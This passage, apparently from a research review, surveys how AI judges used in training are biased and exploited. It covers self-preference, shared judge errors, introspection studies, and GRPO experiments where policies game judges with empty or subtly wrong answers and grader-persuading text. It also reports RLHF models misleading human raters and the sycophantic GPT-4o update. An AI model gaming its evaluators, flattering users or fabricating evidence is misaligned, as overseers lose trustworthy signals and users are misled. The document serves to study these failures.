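In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family. They used judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to score answers from the same families, though no judge scored its own text. Each family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with a gain of 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others instead gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

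Text from their own family was also easier for the judges to predict. On average, they gave each successive token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61%. They present this as a description, not as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

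In that experiment the judge predicts the policy's words, rather than the policy predicting the judge's verdict. But if a judge rewards text to which it assigns high probability, a policy that assigns similar probabilities can produce that text without any information about the judge.

Some of this preference extends to text from other model families. In *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), eight models were shown two descriptions of each product, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, and chose between them. Seven of the eight, including Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models, chose GPT-4's version 79% to 96% of the time. A small group of research assistants, who did not know who had written each description, chose it 28% of the time. The gap was much narrower for summaries of scientific papers. People chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time and the same seven models chose it 70%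 to 82% of the time, so some of the models' preference for AI-written summaries may be justified. All of these models are now old, and newer judges may not share the preference.

A judge's general preference for AI-written text, or for text from its own model family, need not distort training, because a bonus that every answer gets cancels out. But if some answers are more familiar to the judge than others, training favours the familiar ones.

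*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how slight those differences can be. Kim and Choi used the same small model as both policy and judge, and instructed the judge to love a particular animal, such as elephants. The policy wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers and was rewarded according to the probability the judge assigned to each list. Each run was paired with another in which the judge loved a different animal. After 80 training steps, the policy's preferences had moved towards its judge's animal, relative to the paired run, in 17 of the 46 set-ups that produced valid data. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

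No set-up showed a reliable effect with a judge from another family or with larger judges, including one from the policy's own family. These judges' scores still reflected the favourite animal but favoured different strings, which did not move the policy in the same direction. Sharing weights therefore gave the judge a hidden influence that belonging to the same family did not. The effects of sharing weights were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a few per cent, and they seldom altered the policy's answers. The reward was also a raw probability rather than a judgement of quality. Still, the experiment shows a policy becoming more like its judge through scores alone, which could make the judge easier to predict later.

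### Errors that judges share

A judge may also give a policy undeserved credit because both make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge graded other models using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was largest for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

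Developers sometimes use a panel of judges so that one judge's errors do not decide the reward. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same errors. Suppose that each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

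Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges, its effective votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel had

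$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the same sentences was 5.8, which suggests that people's errors overlap much less. But the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would not count as an error. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the systematic biases that people share.

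Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten from five small open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt. With an average correlation of 0.21, the panel had

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

effective votes. Frontier judges were more accurate, but their remaining errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, leaving the three with about 1.4 effective votes. Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (0.42 against 0.40). The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07, so a difference in capability separated the judges' errors far more than a difference in company did.

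Hossain and colleagues point out that a panel's number of effective votes measures lost information and does not predict accuracy. On the same 400 comparisons, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time. The ten open-weight judges had more than twice as many effective votes, but their majority vote was right only 60.3% of the time, counting ties as errors.

A panel remains close to a single target because its judges share part of their bias. Averaging shrinks the part unique to each judge but not the shared part. With Kohli's correlation, going from one judge to nine cuts the variance of the error to 46% of its original level, and adding more similar judges could not bring it below 39%. The shared part also stays the same from one verdict to the next. A policy that learns to exploit it raises its score with most of the panel at once, and a policy that can forecast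 one judge's errors can forecast many of the others'. However, these correlations come from ordinary answers and could be higher or lower on the unusual ones that a policy finds in training.

Even a very different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two typed decision models, which write no text. In the cases where one of these, Jev, was most confidently wrong by human standards, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may reflect a different reading of the rating scale, since the judges mostly gave lower marks than people did. Either way, a policy that learned to score well with an inexpensive classifier would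 probably score well with a language model in many of the same cases.

### Whether a model forecasts itself better than others do

If the policy and the judge are the same model, predicting the judge means that the model is predicting itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have an advantage at predicting their own behaviour. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without reasoning first, a simple property of its answer, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Before fine-tuning, models did little better than always naming the most common result, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples.

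Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), even though that training included no questions about itself.

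One suggestion is that the model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the property. This would explain why the model failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

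Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model could predict itself better than it predicts another model merely because the two models differ, without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes evidence that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this similarity would imply.

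Two newer tests also produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effect of changes to a prompt. Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, and vice versa. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helps an outside model predict its behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger.

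Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to pressure or cheating on a task. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour better, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves had the highest correlation with a given model's behaviour, at 0.35. Frontier models were no better than small ones at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

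The dispute over introspection matters less for judges, because a policy may not need introspection to predict its judge. If similarity explains the advantage, a policy can also benefit when its judge is a related model rather than the same one, which is the more common case. If models mostly know how AI assistants in general behave, a policy may be able to predict an unrelated judge about as well as it predicts a copy of itself.

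The studies also suggest that sharing weights would help most when the judge gives only a short verdict, such as True or False. Binder and colleagues' models could predict short outputs of this kind, but a judge that reasons at length before deciding would be much harder to simulate. Even a short verdict may not be easy to predict without practice, since Llama 3.3 70B forecast its own trivia grades poorly in Ashley and colleagues' study.

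### Learning a judge's flaws from documents

A policy can also learn about its evaluator from text in its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained a model on synthetic documents that described these biases as real, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others that it had learned about only from the documents.

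This experiment links forecasting to exploitation more directly than the leakage and self-preference studies do, because the model used tricks that no scorer had rewarded. However, Marks and colleagues deliberately taught the model to exploit biases, and the documents they trained it on were consistent and written for the experiment. The experiment shows that a model that has learned to pursue high scores can use knowledge of a scorer's biases, but not that ordinary training on web text would produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking relies on the same technique.

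Web text about real judges is less consistent and often out of date. A model that relied on research from 2023 and 2024 would predict that every judge scores padded answers higher, which is no longer true.

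## What happens when models are trained against AI judges

A judge's bias matters in training only if the policy learns to exploit it. Several groups have measured this exploitability by training policies against AI judges and comparing the judges' scores with an independent standard, usually the known answers to maths problems.

### Rewards relative to a group

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them all. GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

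$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. An answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge passes, and about 0.35 if it is one of seven. An undeserved pass therefore moves the policy about seven times as far when every other answer fails as when six others also pass.

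### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. Their judges had an easy job, since they only had to compare the policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Even so, some judges passed answers that contained no mathematics at all. The team took 14 known kinds of empty answer from earlier research and calculated the exposure of each:

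$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of answers the policy writes in each training step, $p$ is the share of its answers that are of this kind, and $f$ is how often the judge wrongly accepts them. Exposure is the expected number of these answers that the judge wrongly accepts per step. The team measured $f$ on 471 problems and $p$ on 4,000 sampled answers before training began.

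The policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, initially wrote empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples. To make them more common, the team fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers with empty ones mixed in. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. Together, the empty answers made up about a quarter of the data.

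The team did 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. Four judges trained policies on both hard and easy prompts, and the other three on hard prompts only. Three of the runs were controls without seeding. The team counted a flaw as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of one kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 runs, and the kind the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. The 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent.

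Six follow-up runs with only two seeded kinds gave the same result, and one of them shows how the calculation works. The policy wrote one kind of empty answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. It wrote the other kind 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted that on 90% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

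The second kind fooled the judge more easily, but the first offered more than twice as many undeserved passes per step, and the policy began exploiting it at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

The policies in the three unseeded control runs exploited nothing in 300 steps, although their judge was the most vulnerable of the seven. Lyu and colleagues calculate that, without seeding, exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every empty answer. The lowest exposure at which exploitation began was about 70 times that. The study therefore shows which flaw a policy exploits once it already produces several kinds of bad answer, but not that a small model would start producing them in ordinary training.

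A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, policies exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard prompts, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Vulnerability also varied widely between judges, even on the simple task of comparing two answers. One small judge built for checking answers accepted each kind of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6 35B, released in 2026, accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8 27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5%.

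All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers pass, which helps explain this. The vulnerable judges passed about a fifth of all answers to hard prompts and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an undeserved pass earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. On an easy prompt, an empty answer that the judge accepts 61% of the time does no better than an honest attempt. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for part of the contrast.

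Judges that score with rubrics also have flaws that policies don't learn to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to such judges. Gupta and Joshi report that in tests of this kind with eight added biases, policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

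### Wrong answers that look right

Policies make ordinary mistakes without seeding, and some of these mistakes look like good work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen 2.5 models on primary-school word problems. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. A Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at first and 91% later, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With an OLMo judge of 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

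The accepted answers were fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

These policies began to exploit their judges within about 50 steps, perhaps because undeserved passes were common from the start. The smaller policy initially got about three-quarters of its practice answers wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge passed about 27% of those. So roughly one answer in five earned an undeserved pass, compared with about one in 77 for the better-placed empty answer in Lyu and colleagues' example. The comparison is loose because plausible mistakes come in many forms, whereas the policy could copy an empty answer word for word.

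Wang also ran a control that used the true answers to supply the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve when trained against them. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance, so the training recipe may partly explain its lack of progress.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. Wang measures how much a judge is fooled by taking the rise in its acceptance rate for wrong answers during training and dividing it by the largest rise possible. A judge that accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later would score 0.5, because the rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training the smaller policy produced scores of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The policy was also a Qwen model, so belonging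 to the same family did not make the judge especially easy to exploit here. But the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones, which could have hidden such an effect.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model, Qwen3 4B, both answer word problems and judge its own answers. Zhou trained it with an algorithm that makes accepted answers more likely than rejected ones, rather than with GRPO. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou based the reward on the true answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

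Zhou also derived a limit on how far a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy. If $a$ is the accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

At an accuracy of 20%, the gap can be at most 80 points, and after training it was 74. In a test where the model could reason first, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was about 9 points. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard prompts, since a policy that is usually right gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake.

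When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the policy exploited the judge in three runs, raising acceptance without any gain in accuracy. Acceptance did not rise in the other two.

Zhou's judge, Qwen3 4B, solved 93% of the problems correctly when it worked alone, so it could have caught most of the errors. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when instructed to recompute each one, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The policy was therefore exploiting the judge's tendency to accept a solution it was shown. A hurried person might also miss an error in the last line of a tidy solution. Neither Wang nor Zhou asked people to mark the same answers, so their results don't show that human raters would have done better.

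### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that have no answer key. The researchers used a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as their gold standard. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model. The researchers then used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO.

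Most policies trained against the judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point nor giving the judge a rubric written by the gold-standard judge prevented the fall.

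The gold-standard scores of policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs of a high-scoring policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was instead writing text meant to persuade the grader that a useless response was a good one. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. It still worked after they rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to counter it.

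It also worked on another judge. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But a second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar means to score 86.2% on the hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing.

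Agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers did not predict these results. The largest judge without reasoning had an alpha of 0.88 with the gold-standard judge, slightly higher than the smaller reasoning judge's 0.86. Yet gold-standard scores fell sharply for models trained against the judge without reasoning and rose sharply for those trained against the reasoning judge.

When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the policies fooled the judge they trained against but not the gold-standard judge, so reasoning alone did not make the difference. A plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy trained against the first also learns to fool the second.

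The researchers clearly did better than the judges here, since they saw through the outputs as soon as they read them. But they were experts looking for problems, and training had shaped the outputs to persuade a language model. Training against human raters would not have rewarded this style and might have produced outputs that persuaded people instead.

### Exploits that carry over to other judges

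To check whether a policy has really improved, researchers often have a different judge score it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two judges from other model families, reasoning that a policy could not raise their scores just by exploiting its training reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, though it acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree.

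A second judge can expose an exploit that works only on the first, but it will miss one that works on both. Zhou measured how often this happens by having other judges score the wrong answers that Qwen3 4B wrote before and after training against itself:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
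| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

The increases matter more than the final figures, because these judges accepted many wrong answers to begin with. Acceptance rose by 26 points for the training judge, 20 for its larger relative, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. The exploits therefore carried over to the other three judges, but more weakly to Gemma and Llama, which come from other families.

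Zhou also trained a policy to satisfy Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama together. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, a larger increase than after training against a single judge. Training against a panel may push a policy towards mistakes that almost any judge would accept, because tricks that work on only one judge get no reward.

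Wang found less transfer. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored 0.07 to 0.36 against the Llama judge, where 1 means that the judge accepts everything. A policy may have to write more broadly convincing answers to get past a stronger judge. But both studies used small models and primary-school mathematics, so transfer between frontier judges could be stronger or weaker.

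The outputs in Liu and colleagues' study fooled much stronger judges than the one used in training. But this doesn't clearly show transfer between unrelated models, because the training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI.

Second judges sometimes detect problems that the training judge misses. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model on medical questions with a weak judge, which credited the model with meeting more and more of the rubric's criteria. A panel of frontier models found that the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge there was no such trend, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric accurately, so the fault was in the rubric.

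A gap between two judges therefore shows a problem, but the lack of a gap doesn't rule one out. Comparing judges is a stronger check when the second judge has information the first lacked. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics*, for example, the outside judges had a reference answer to compare with.

Transfer also means that a policy can mislead a judge without information about which model will score it. If the same convincing mistakes work on most judges, what the policy learns from one will help it mislead others, including those its developer uses for evaluation. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies often make the same errors, which suggests that this could apply to frontier models too.

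### Training with an opponent

The largest models in these experiments were Google DeepMind's. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour. The judge's scores kept rising, but the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

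By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary written as if it were someone else's assessment of them, such as the judge's. The judge's own evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The team's remedy was a debate in which a critic, played by the same model, argues that each solution is wrong, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. If the solver receives a reward of $r$, the critic receives $1-r$. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, so the critic's job is to make the reward more accurate.

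With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop training.

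The critic learned to sway the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge preferred, and accuracy collapsed as a result. The team then required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long. The critic still used bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations from the solver when the team weakened the judge. In some runs the team told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it learned the same adversarial habits because they earned more reward.

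How well debate worked depended on the judge. The team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, policies then exploited the weakened judge much faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy debate achieved with the normal judge. When the judge instead picked the better of two solutions, the policy exploited those comparisons even faster than single verdicts.

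Another experiment suggests why policies exploit judges so easily. The team repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The policy trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while the policy trained on the judge's scores had a much smaller gap in rewards. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a policy can learn a trick on a few prompts and use it on many others.

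Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will expose flaws in it, however intelligent the source is. This would also apply to a reward model fitted to human choices. Similarly, when policies are trained on human approval, their scores rise without their work improving.

### Trial and error, or a picture of the judge

Lyu and colleagues' results look like trial and error rather than prediction. A policy that could predict its judge would presumably have chosen the kind of empty answer the judge was most likely to accept. Instead, the policies adopted whichever kind was earning the most undeserved passes, even when another kind was more likely to fool the judge. However, the policies came from a small model with seeded habits, which is not where prediction is most likely to appear, so a larger model might behave differently.

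Text written for the grader looks more like evidence that a policy represents its judge, although DeepMind's prompt for the solver mentioned a judge who had to be convinced, so the policy did not have to infer that one existed. Sentences about the judge could also have become more common because they happened to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues' test, which changes a model's beliefs about its grader, could distinguish between these explanations, but none of the training experiments here included it.

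In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come closer to showing that a policy can adapt to what a particular evaluator rewards. They used GRPO to train 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with a judge that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be with each reply. Half of the users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their political views. The prompts contained clues to which users these were, such as their writing style.

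Many of the models learned to give these users more harmful or more flattering replies than they gave to others. Larger models did this more in two of the three settings, but less in the third, where the model acted as a therapist and the prompt described the user's vulnerabilities. A model that responds to clues about what will earn approval has learned more than a uniform habit, but it could still be following a simple association between a style of message and a style of reply.

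Exposure predicts exploitation well for known, distinct flaws, but the study also suggests that it may miss a tendency that grows gradually. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 100 replies from each model in each setting before training, and these gave little indication of which models would later exploit the users. Signs of later exploitation might have been visible from the start, because GRPO can reinforce only what a policy already writes. Three Qwen models showed no difference between the two groups of users before training, but one of them ended up exploiting the vulnerable group more than smaller models did.

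The users were simulated, and a language model supplied every reward. Real users might have liked the same replies less or more.

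## Models trained on human approval, and direct comparisons of the two

Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that policies trained against AI judges can score higher while becoming less accurate. Policies can also exploit human approval, though usually through a reward model. To show that people, and not only the reward model, overrate a policy's answers, researchers need human raters to judge those answers and a gold standard to check the ratings against.

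### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs. Readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests for checking the code.

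The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so it imitated the raters instead. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters.

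Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, and ten engineering and computing students judged the programs. None of them knew which answers or programs came from the trained model. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
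|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, but hardly any more outputs were correct. In the worst case, the raters were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors weren't due to less effort. But they had only three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read at an ordinary pace, so they depended on the model's argument. Models trained on the true answers misled raters far less often.

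The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict those tests. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles easy inputs passes anyone's easy tests. Either way, the raters' checking habits were regular enough for a model to exploit them without ever receiving a verdict from those raters.

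### A dispute about the set-up

Wen and colleagues present their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received only the opening of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check these openings, and it classified 86% to 89% as containing too little information to answer the question. When the policy could not find the right answer, it could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

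They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

It is less clear which change removed the hacking. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to about chance, yet the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but does not by itself explain the hacking. They did not rerun the human study or retrain the coding model. The code also cut short the text of about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the coding result.

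In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend hiding the passage from the reward model trained on verdicts about arguments. They say that real raters lack the time to check long texts and that many developers cannot afford to train on long inputs. The critics answer that in the earlier work that inspired this design, judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

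The human measurements still hold, because the raters did have the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the policy's training. But the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers, since a developer would normally give the policy enough information to do the task.

### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. Unlike paid raters, users follow no instructions and judge replies to their own questions, often about their own lives.

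The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

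Human approval also failed as a safeguard before release. A small group of users tried the update, and the results suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. People whose job was to look for faults could therefore notice the problem, even though users rewarded it in the moment.

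This is strong evidence that a policy can exploit users' approval, but it does not show how much the buttons contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It also does not say whether people or AI models supplied the main reward signal.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

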